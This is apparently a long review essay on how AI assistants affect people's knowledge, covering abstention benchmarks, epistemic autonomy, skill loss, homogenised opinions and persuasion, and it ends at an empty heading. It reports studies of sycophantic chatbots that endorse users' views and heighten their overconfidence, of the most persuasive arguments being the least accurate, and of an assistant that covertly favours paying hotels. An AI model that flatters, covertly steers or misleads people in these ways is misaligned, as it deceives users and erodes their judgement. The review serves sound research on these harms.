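Between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Google's models learned to abstain without getting more questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon abstains even more and probably also knows more, since version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two thirds of the time instead of abstaining. So the models of 2026 both know more and abstain more, in proportions that depend on the developer.

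Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

A low error rate alone can be misleading. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong rather than partial or declined. In one snapshot, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can achieve this by declining almost every question. Accuracy alone is also incomplete. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a test Google derived from SimpleQA, but that figure doesn't show how many of the rest were wrong.

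All these tests use questions that have an answer. AbstentionBench (2025) also includes questions with missing information or false premises. Using it, Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Abstaining when information is missing matters more for the patient who doesn't mention warfarin, because the model should ask what else the patient takes instead of replying "I don't know".

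### What people do when an assistant sounds unsure

An assistant can also give an answer and say how sure it is. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. They seemed to do better because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

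Highlighting doubtful passages can help too. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people research products with an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong details. Without a warning, people relied on the errors. Colour-coding the information by the model's confidence helped them notice mistakes and make more accurate decisions.

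Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate. People were better at judging the answers when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's own confidence.

These experiments are encouraging because they measured people's judgements and not just their opinion of the system. But the benefit depends on warnings appearing mainly on wrong answers. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and attaches warnings to 20. If 15 of the warnings are on wrong answers, a reader who double-checks only the answers with warnings can catch 15 of the 20 errors. If the warnings are random, the same effort catches four errors on average, and the reader may soon stop paying attention to them. Kalai and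 colleagues note that it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer from people who disregard warnings.

### What abstention costs

An assistant that says it does not know will sometimes withhold an answer that would have been right. Per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, and 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That could be true when someone wants ideas to look up, but it is very unlikely when they want to know whether two drugs are safe to take together.

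A cautious assistant may also lose its users. In an article for The Conversation in September 2025, the computer scientist Wei Xing predicted that people would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it replied "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. This is only a forecast, and people might accept fewer answers if they could see that the rest were better. But companies have some reason to fear losing users, and the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits had stopped declining questions by August 2025. Users who switch to a less cautious assistant will get a guess anyway, so one company's caution may do little good unless its competitors follow.

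How well a model abstains also varies by subject and language. Artificial Analysis reports that the top models in the six subject areas of its AA-Omniscience test come from three different companies, so an assistant that is dependable on law may be less so on health. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods for deciding when to abstain performed up to 20.5% worse in languages with little training text than in those with plenty.

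Better calibration would not remove all of this unevenness. If models abstain on facts that appear rarely in their training text, they will abstain most often on people, places and languages that few have written about. A refusal is still safer than an invented answer for users who ask about these subjects, but they get less from the assistant than someone who asks in English about a famous subject.

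## When does relying on an assistant reduce a person's epistemic autonomy?

Nobody can check most of what they believe, so readers who rarely open a citation may not have given up any independence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that trying to check everything would often be irrational, because someone who did so alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, though he had the evidence for neither.

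Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something on another person's authority. If A has good reasons to believe a claim, and B has good reasons to think that A does, then B has good reasons to believe it too, even if B couldn't follow A's reasoning. A patient can accept a doctor's warning about ibuprofen and warfarin on these grounds. The patient can also ask other doctors whether this one is competent, but then relies on those doctors instead. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known where a given number in it came from.

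Believing something without checking it is therefore not enough to show that a person has lost autonomy. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, likewise argues that people can believe on authority and still value autonomy. Anyone who objects to relying on assistants has to identify what makes this worse than relying on a good doctor.

### Where dependence goes wrong

Under Hardwig's conditions, a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. When an assistant quotes the warfarin leaflet, the chain runs from the patient through the assistant and the leaflet to the people who studied the drug. When the model answers from memory, the chain may not end with anyone who has the evidence, and the patient usually can't tell whether it does.

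Hardwig also thought a layperson could reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who was lying or had a stake in the answer, but the layperson has to find this out first. In the example by Gabriel and colleagues, a user whose assistant favours hotels that have paid for access has no reason to suspect the bias. Hardwig worried less about bias among specialists because their colleagues would expose it, but usually no specialist reads a private conversation with a chatbot.

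Relying on a single source reduces a person's epistemic autonomy further. A patient who doubts one doctor can see another who trained elsewhere, but someone who puts every question to the same assistant never sees where another source would disagree. Asking a second assistant may not help, because it may have learned from much the same text.

Users may also get out of practice at spotting unreliable sources if an assistant does all their checking. Hardwig expected a layperson who asked the right questions to catch only the more obvious quacks, and even that takes some practice. And someone who holds a belief without any reasons of their own, even reasons to trust its source, won't know what would count against it.

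Gabriel and colleagues took a procedural idea of autonomy from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, one that concerns how people arrive at a choice, whatever they choose. Roughly, people are autonomous if they can reflect critically on what moves them and accept or change it, without interference that undermines this reflection. The same test works for beliefs. A patient who trusts a pharmacist because of the pharmacist's training is autonomous even after ten years without checking anything, as long as they would notice a reason to stop trusting the pharmacist and act on it. Relying on an assistant reduces autonomy when it weakens a person's ability to notice and act on such reasons, or hides the reasons from them.

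### Delegating an inquiry and handing over a belief

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) distinguishes between delegating an inquiry and handing over the belief itself. Someone who asks an assistant to collect the arguments for and against a policy and then makes up their own mind has delegated the inquiry, while someone who supports the policy mainly because the assistant endorsed it has handed over the belief. The paper calls the second case belief offloading and gives three conditions for it: the person believes a claim because of the AI system's output, reasons from it or acts on it, and keeps doing so over time.

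In one everyday example, a newcomer to Cambridge goes to the supermarket Waitrose on a chatbot's recommendation and is still shopping there months later, although the cheaper ALDI would have suited them better. In a second case, the newcomer asks for a supermarket with good prices and quality, learns that Waitrose is closer but more expensive, and picks ALDI. The chatbot does the searching in both cases, but only the second newcomer chooses based on their own priorities.

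Relying on an assistant can reduce a person's epistemic autonomy without their noticing. An assistant that collects arguments also chooses which ones to include, and someone who reads only those may feel that they decided alone. Guingrich and colleagues' first condition allows for this because it concerns what caused the belief, whether or not the person is aware of that cause.

The account is harder to defend when the adviser is a reliable doctor. A patient who gives up ibuprofen on the doctor's advice, and avoids it for the next ten years, seems to have handed over a belief in the same way. Guingrich and colleagues try to distinguish human testimony by arguing that an AI system generates or frames a claim instead of passing on a belief that someone else holds. But doctors also put advice together themselves, and an assistant that quotes a leaflet passes on somebody's belief. So handing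 over a belief can't be harmful in itself. The harm in the supermarket case arises because nobody asks what the newcomer cares about and the newcomer doesn't reconsider.

### Does the source need an inner check?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the problem to the system itself. They argue that a doctor can check a diagnosis against the evidence, doubt it and withdraw it, whereas a language model only ranks possible continuations by likelihood and so has no internal way to test a claim. They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. In their view, the harm remains even when the answers are accurate, and grows as models become more persuasive.

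This would explain why the same sentence deserves more trust from a doctor than from a chatbot. But part of their complaint is that users get a finished answer without judging it themselves, which is also true of a doctor's patients. A source can also deserve trust without checking its own beliefs. Parents can reasonably rely on a thermometer, which has no beliefs to revise, because the manufacturer has tested it and they can compare it with another.

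Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that models cannot track their own reliability and must always produce an answer is also too strong. Models can decline to answer, and GPT-4o did so more often when its internal confidence was lower. These confidence signals are imperfect, though, and the more important difference may be that a model, unlike a doctor, has no licence that can be taken away.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give a better account of the doctor example. They point out that a doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, which creates a potential for harm. Harm depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's best interest as the patient sees it, which is why the profession requires ethical training. Much of the patient's protection therefore comes from the institutions around the doctor and the chance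 of a second opinion. Assistants could have similar protections, so the way they produce text doesn't settle whether relying on them is harmful.

### Reported effort and tested skill

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI tools in knowledge work and collected 936 examples of that use. Workers more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Participants also described shifting their effort from doing tasks to checking and adapting the tool's output.

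The survey by Lee and colleagues relies on people's own accounts of their thinking, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to observe in oneself. It can't show whether trusting the tool makes people think less or whether people who think less about a task come to trust the tool more. People can also put less effort into a task without losing the ability to do it.

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, tested how well people could justify a recommendation after using an assistant. They had 91 German students research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are a health risk, randomly assigning them to use ChatGPT-3.5 or Google. After 20 minutes, the students wrote a recommendation without their notes. The ChatGPT group found the task less demanding but gave weaker justifications, averaging 1.20 out of a possible 7, compared with 1.87 for the Google group.

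Both scores are low, and the chatbot dates from spring 2023. The result may be consistent with AISI's finding that people learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from search, because AISI tested what people knew, while Stadler and colleagues tested how well they could justify a recommendation. A person could learn the right answer from an assistant and still be less able to defend it, and being able to defend an answer is closer to epistemic autonomy than knowing it.

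Newer experiments have tested how people perform after losing access to an assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, some participants could use GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked without it from the start.

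The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group. Weak participants in the GPT-5 group could pass this screen by copying its answers, so they stayed in the study. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% compared with 77%). They then grouped participants by how they said they had used the assistant.

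| Group in the second experiment | People | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 277 | 77% |
| Used AI mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 37 | 89% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. The 89% for people who ignored the assistant suggests that such differences mattered, although the groups had similar scores on the three easy screening problems.

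Loss of practice probably explains some of the effect, but loss of patience might too. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. Participants' pay didn't depend on answering correctly. The session took about 15 minutes, so the experiments don't show that anyone lost a skill permanently.

### Evidence over months and years

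Liu and colleagues also describe a longer trial by Bastani and others, with about 1,000 high school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised students' maths practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on later exams taken without AI.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same pattern outside experiments. They used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and did not detectably change among ten-year-olds. In supervised placement tests, students' response times on the two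 types of problem did not diverge in this way.

The researchers then examined 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. The odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have answered 60% correctly, they would now answer about 53% correctly, though the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to just under 60%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without chatbots.

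Nobody observed the students using AI, and the study times and test answers came from separate datasets, so Rismanchian and colleagues infer the link between them. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS. Still, the study is the best evidence here that the effect extends beyond a single session. Newer students know less than earlier ones did, which suggests they never learned the material. The study doesn't show adults losing skills they already had.

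Not every lost skill matters for autonomy. *Position* argues that writing and computers mostly reorganised people's thinking, and that the danger is delegating without any structure. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Losing a skill is more worrying when people need it to notice that the tool is wrong. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a restaurant bill is ten times too high, and losing that ability would be much more serious.

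It also matters who loses the skill. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that epistemic autonomy is still an appropriate ideal for people who serve as experts. If the pharmacist checks the warfarin patient's question with the same assistant and accepts its answer, the patient no longer has an independent second opinion.

### When assistants strengthen judgement

Some results from this research are encouraging. In the trial by Bastani and others, a tutoring version of the assistant that guided students through problems partly avoided the harm. Lee and colleagues cite early studies in which AI feedback improved the quality and logical structure of people's writing, especially for weaker students and less confident speakers of English. Other researchers have used conversations with a language model to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories.

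These results mostly come from people who worked through a problem with the assistant instead of just asking it for an answer. But better writing with AI feedback doesn't show that someone writes better without it, and a person who gives up a conspiracy theory has a more accurate belief but isn't necessarily better at judging the next one. Few studies have tested whether people reason better on their own after using an assistant, so there is less evidence of benefit than of harm.

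### Signs of harm in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people hand over important decisions in daily life. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for situations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might ask an assistant to write their objection to a building project, then submit text that doesn't reflect their position.

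Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, but appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At least moderate potential for one of the harms appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software. In these cases, the assistant rarely invented facts and more often agreed with what the user already believed, such as that a partner was a narcissist.

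A low rate per conversation can still affect many people. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a one in three chance of at least one severe case. The risk is almost certainly concentrated among fewer users, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because they examined each conversation separately.

In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with at least moderate potential for harm and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower when users had acted against their values, often because they later regretted a message Claude had written for them. This pattern fits the procedural idea of autonomy, since people can't revise a belief if they don't notice anything wrong with it.

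The share of rated conversations with these patterns rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because of changes in the assistant, its users, or the kinds of people who leave ratings. The study also measured what happened to people in a conversation, not their abilities, so its figures would not include someone who received only accurate answers but could no longer check them.

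### What HumanAgencyBench tests

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 assistants directly, using 3,000 messages from imaginary users. One language model wrote the messages and another scored the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for each fault, so the averages below are scores, not pass rates.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average |
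|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
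| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |

Some low marks reflect clear failures. When students asked for help without the answer, the typical reply explained everything and then gave the answer. Other low marks depend on a disputed view of autonomy. A model loses marks for recommending whether to quit a job, but by Hardwig's argument, following well-informed advice can be rational. Human raters also disagreed about the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while the judge model's agreement with the human average was 0.58.

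Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. The tests use single messages in English, and the newest models tested date from 2025. The tests can't show whether a high-scoring assistant leaves real people more autonomous. But these behaviours don't automatically improve in newer models. Some Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

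Of these behaviours, asking clarifying questions helps most when someone asks about ibuprofen without mentioning that they take warfarin. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% on asking them, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%.

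## Do assistants make people's beliefs more alike, or more divided?

When one person stops checking what an assistant tells them, the harm may be limited to that person, but millions of people relying on a few assistants could change the range of opinion in a whole society.

Suppose a thousand residents ask assistants whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The assistants may give similar answers drawn from the same few web pages, the residents may send the council similar letters, and their opinions may move closer together. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, someone can send a letter full of an assistant's phrases and still vote against what it recommended. Researchers have often measured how similar the answers and the writing are, and sometimes the sources, but rarely whether the spread of people's beliefs changes.

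### Similar answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and used these to score the similarity of each pair of answers, with 1 for the closest possible match. The average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a description of an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a sentence with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

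It is hard to say whether 0.8 is high. Jiang and colleagues compared it only with answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and they called this a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. The original answers passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity.

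Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. They didn't collect answers from people, so we don't know whether people would choose a river as often. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt made answers more varied.

When people want information, the range of claims matters more than the choice of metaphor. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, from K-pop to nuclear weapons, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated a diversity score that ecologists use for counting species:

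D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims that belong to group i. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and the other three make up 10% each, D is about 2.6.

Newer models mostly scored higher than older ones, whereas a steady narrowing would produce lower scores over time. But every model scored lower than the top 40 pages from a Google search, which averaged 3,110. GPT-5, the best model, averaged 2,621. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5's information as at least 18.7% less varied than Google's, but the correct figure is about 16%, because Google's score is 18.7% higher than GPT-5's. Retrieval raised the models' average score from about 940 to about 1,600.

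But hardly anyone reads 40 web pages. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that users rarely look beyond the first ten search results, and often not beyond the first three. If everyone who searches for "democracy" reads the same three pages, together they may see a narrower range of claims than people who each ask an assistant in their own words. The study by Wright and colleagues is good evidence about what models produce, but it doesn't settle whether switching from search to an assistant narrows the range of claims a population reads.

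### Similar writing

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known experiment on writing, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea or for up to five. Readers who didn't know about the AI rated the stories by people with access to five ideas 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than those by people who worked alone. The usefulness rating included how publishable a story seemed. The least creative writers gained most.

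Stories by people with access to AI ideas were also more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others in its group. The effect was modest, about a tenth of the range among people who wrote alone, and access to five ideas had about the same effect. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the AI but readers as a group get less variety.

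To check this finding, Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, remeasured the stories with three other embedding programs, and the assisted stories were more alike under all three. The effect reversed when they applied a common statistical correction, but they traced the reversal to the correction itself, which exaggerates small differences between typical texts.

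Outside experiments, the evidence that AI has made writing more alike is weaker. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum became unusually similar after ChatGPT appeared. Liu and Shu found that the similarity score mostly reflected the comments' length. Longer comments score as more alike, and the average length had fallen from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 before levelling off. As the comments shrank, they appeared to grow more varied, and this apparent trend stopped when their length levelled off. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals remained. On two technical Stack Exchange sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release, which also produced a false sign of homogenisation.

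When length is taken into account, left-leaning and right-leaning users on two Reddit forums came to write more alike between 2019 and 2022. This convergence stopped before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have caused it.

Similar wording can also carry different content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and others analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models made the style more uniform but left the core content unchanged. A thousand residents could send the council equally polished letters and still disagree about the charge.

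### Different sources

People who use AI search don't all see the same sources. Kirsten and colleagues sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five AI search systems. Of the websites that Google's AI summaries used as sources, 53% were missing from the top ten ordinary results and 27% from the top 100. When the researchers repeated the queries two months later, only 18% of the pages used for the summaries were the same, compared with 45% of the ordinary results. The AI answers often covered about as many aspects of a topic as ordinary search did.

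When a question called for "yes", "no" or "neither", AI systems also changed their verdict five minutes later in up to 27% of cases. Two neighbours who ask about the congestion charge on the same evening could therefore get different recommendations. This inconsistency makes the systems less reliable, but it also makes everyone less likely to end up with the same opinion.

A wider set of websites can still have fewer owners. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that, compared with ordinary search, AI search drew more on Google-owned websites and less on popular, educational and government sites. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that AI search systems differ greatly in the sources they cite, but did not test whether this affects what users believe.

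### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Similar answers could gradually produce similar beliefs if models and people keep learning from each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how this might work:

1. People express their opinions to a model, and developers use data from people to train it.
2. The model combines these opinions and repeats the result to everyone.
3. Users treat the model's answer as independent evidence, although it partly contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice and become surer of it.
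4. The model then learns from these surer opinions, and the cycle repeats.

If a resident believes the charge would cut traffic by a tenth, and an assistant that has learned from people like them gives the same figure, the resident has less independent support for it than they seem to, because the assistant is partly repeating what those people already believe.

The paper turns this into a mathematical model, in which people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making new measurements of their own, which contain random errors. N is the number of people plus the one AI system, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is how much weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. Everyone settles on a false value if:

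(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Otherwise, they all eventually reach the truth. With 100 people and an AI system, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

This low threshold depends on the AI giving each person the same weight however many users it has. If the AI instead averages its users' beliefs, each of 100 people gets a weight of 0.01, and the left side becomes λ₂. Lock-in then happens only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each voice less weight in a larger group. They add that fact-checking, and knowledge that models don't get from people, would work against lock-in.

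They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 people and an authority those people consulted. The authority read everyone's opinion on a topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and sent back a combined view. Opinions that began far apart ended close together on all four topics, usually near one end of the scale. The simulation shows that this loop alone can produce agreement among language models instructed to consult an authority. But the simulated people had no friends, newspapers or new evidence, and real people may defer less readily than a language model playing them.

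The result also depends on what the central model does. In another simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral pulled opinions within a group towards the middle. People became more alike in both simulations, but in this one they became moderate rather than extreme.

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied these were, focusing on those about morality, politics or religion. The variety fell over time among GPT-4's users but rose among GPT-3.5's.

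The researchers also studied what happened when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three switches they could study. They then followed the most active 1% of users to check that the change didn't come from different people arriving. All six measures fell after the switches, but only two of the falls were statistically clear, and the fall on the main measure was not one of them.

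Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened. The new version may have been better at some tasks than others, leading people to bring it a different mix of requests. The data also record what people typed, which is a poor guide to what they believe, since someone can ask an assistant about fewer political topics without changing their mind about any of them.

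### Agreement and certainty

Sycophancy should have the opposite effect from a shared answer, since an assistant that agrees with everyone leaves their disagreements in place. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave opinionated messages to five chatbots, and all five tended to agree, though to different degrees. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes more recent research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situation, and users trusted these chatbots more.

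Assistants that agree with people appear to make them surer of their views. Rathje and others (2025), cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), found that sycophantic AI made people more overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also reported unearned confidence, in a study where 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant over eight rounds, and the agreeable version left them less inclined to act considerately towards the other person.

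These studies don't all measure the same thing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have used "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a factual error, taking the user's side in a quarrel, or supporting the user's politics. An assistant could do one of these without doing the others. The experiments also compare assistants that researchers set up to agree or not to agree, so they show the effects of sycophancy but not how much of it people encounter in ordinary use.

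*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that after people saw an AI's answers in a fact-checking task, their beliefs clustered more at the ends of the scale. Greater certainty like this isn't always a sign of harm, because people should become surer of answers that are correct.

When an assistant argues with people, their views often become less extreme. In two experiments summarised by the Social Science Research Council, a chatbot argued against participants' most polarised political opinions, and those opinions softened. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that polarisation also fell when a chatbot posing as a supporter of the participant's own party disagreed with them, or when one posing as a supporter of the other party agreed.

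The method doesn't always work. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment with 527 Americans, found that the effect depended on the design of the dialogue. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated controversial topics, some with a personalised model, and hardly changed their stated opinions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests that people with more extreme views may hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees, but this is closer to a hypothesis than a measured effect because it came from reading the conversations.

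### Persuasion and debunking

Costello and others (2024) had people talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed, such as that the American government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues report in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that three rounds of conversation reduced belief in such theories by up to 20%, and that the effect could still be present two months later. The conversations made participants' beliefs more like those of the rest of the population and, in this case, more accurate.

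The same ability can spread errors. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes three experiments that Hackenburg and others published in Science. Arguments packed with information persuaded people most, but the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. The number of facts in an argument is therefore a poor test of its quality, particularly for someone who doesn't check any of them.

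The size of the effect varies a great deal. In early trials that Summerfield and colleagues review, messages written by GPT-3 raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by about two to four percentage points. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), the average attitude score rose from 25.4 before a conversation to 35.8 afterwards, or 0.59 standard deviations. The model's supposed nationality, American or Chinese, made no detectable difference. Both sets of results are based on attitudes measured soon after people read or heard the arguments, so they may overstate any lasting change.

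An assistant can influence people without openly arguing. Qiu and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others (2023), in which writing with an opinionated language model affected people's own views. If everyone wrote with the same slanted assistant, this influence should make opinions converge on its slant, but it would push conservatives and liberals apart if they chose assistants with opposite slants.

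There is little evidence that tailoring arguments to each person makes them more effective. Summerfield and colleagues found three studies that directly tested how targeted messages from language models affect attitudes, and targeting made no clear difference in any of them.

### What happens to the spread of opinions

To tell whether an assistant has made people's opinions more alike, researchers have to compare the spread of opinions before and after people use it. The average can't show this. If every resident's support for the congestion charge rises by one point, the average rises but residents disagree as much as before.

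*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) did this with 4,088 Americans and six leading models. Most participants spent about ten minutes discussing policy proposals with a model, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules and energy, while a control group chatted about travel. The proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the proposals in small groups.

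| Change on a scale from 0 to 10 | After talking to a model | After a deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinions (standard deviation) | +0.10 to +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Gap between average Democrat and Republican | +0.03 | −0.31 |

Opinions became slightly more spread out after people talked to a model, but this may be due to chance, because the increase wasn't clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). The change of 0.03 in the partisan gap is effectively zero. So a single conversation didn't make people's opinions more alike, and there is only weak evidence that it made them more spread out.

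The models still influenced people's opinions. About 44% of participants who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views, and on average opinions moved in similar directions to those in the deliberative polls. The six models had very similar effects. That is some reason to doubt that people's views will diverge merely because they use different companies' assistants, although all six models were discussing policy in a neutral setting. People in the polls also heard from one another, which may be why their opinions converged and the chatbot users' didn't.

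The main weakness of this evidence is that a ten-minute conversation can't show what happens to people's beliefs after a year with an assistant that remembers what they like to hear.

A more optimistic claim, which has had wide attention, comes from Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which reports that all the leading chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions. According to Hvylya, each chatbot discussed 61 topics with simulated users, half of whom had a political background modelled on real Americans' beliefs. UnHerd called the analysis questionable at best. The results are useful evidence about what chatbots write to users with strong opinions, but they can't show whether real people would change their minds.

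### When agreement is harmful

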